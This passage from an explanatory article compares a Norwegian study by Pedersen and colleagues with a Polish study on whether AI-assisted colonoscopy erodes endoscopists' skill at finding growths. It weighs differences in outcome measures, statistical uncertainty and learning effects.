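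Pedersen and colleagues tested whether using AI causes a lasting loss of skill. Their 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after AI was withdrawn. The experienced group found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its withdrawal. The inexperienced group's rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

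Both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would fit Osmani's idea of a change in habits. The studies also measured different outcomes, because the Norwegian one ignored growths smaller than 5 mm. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the endoscopists may mostly have missed smaller growths that the Norwegian study would not have counted.

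The Norwegian results also do not rule out a modest loss of skill, since the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall of about five percentage points. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced group was also still learning, and an average of about 17 months separated the first and last phases, so ordinary practice could have hidden any skill they lost by using AI.
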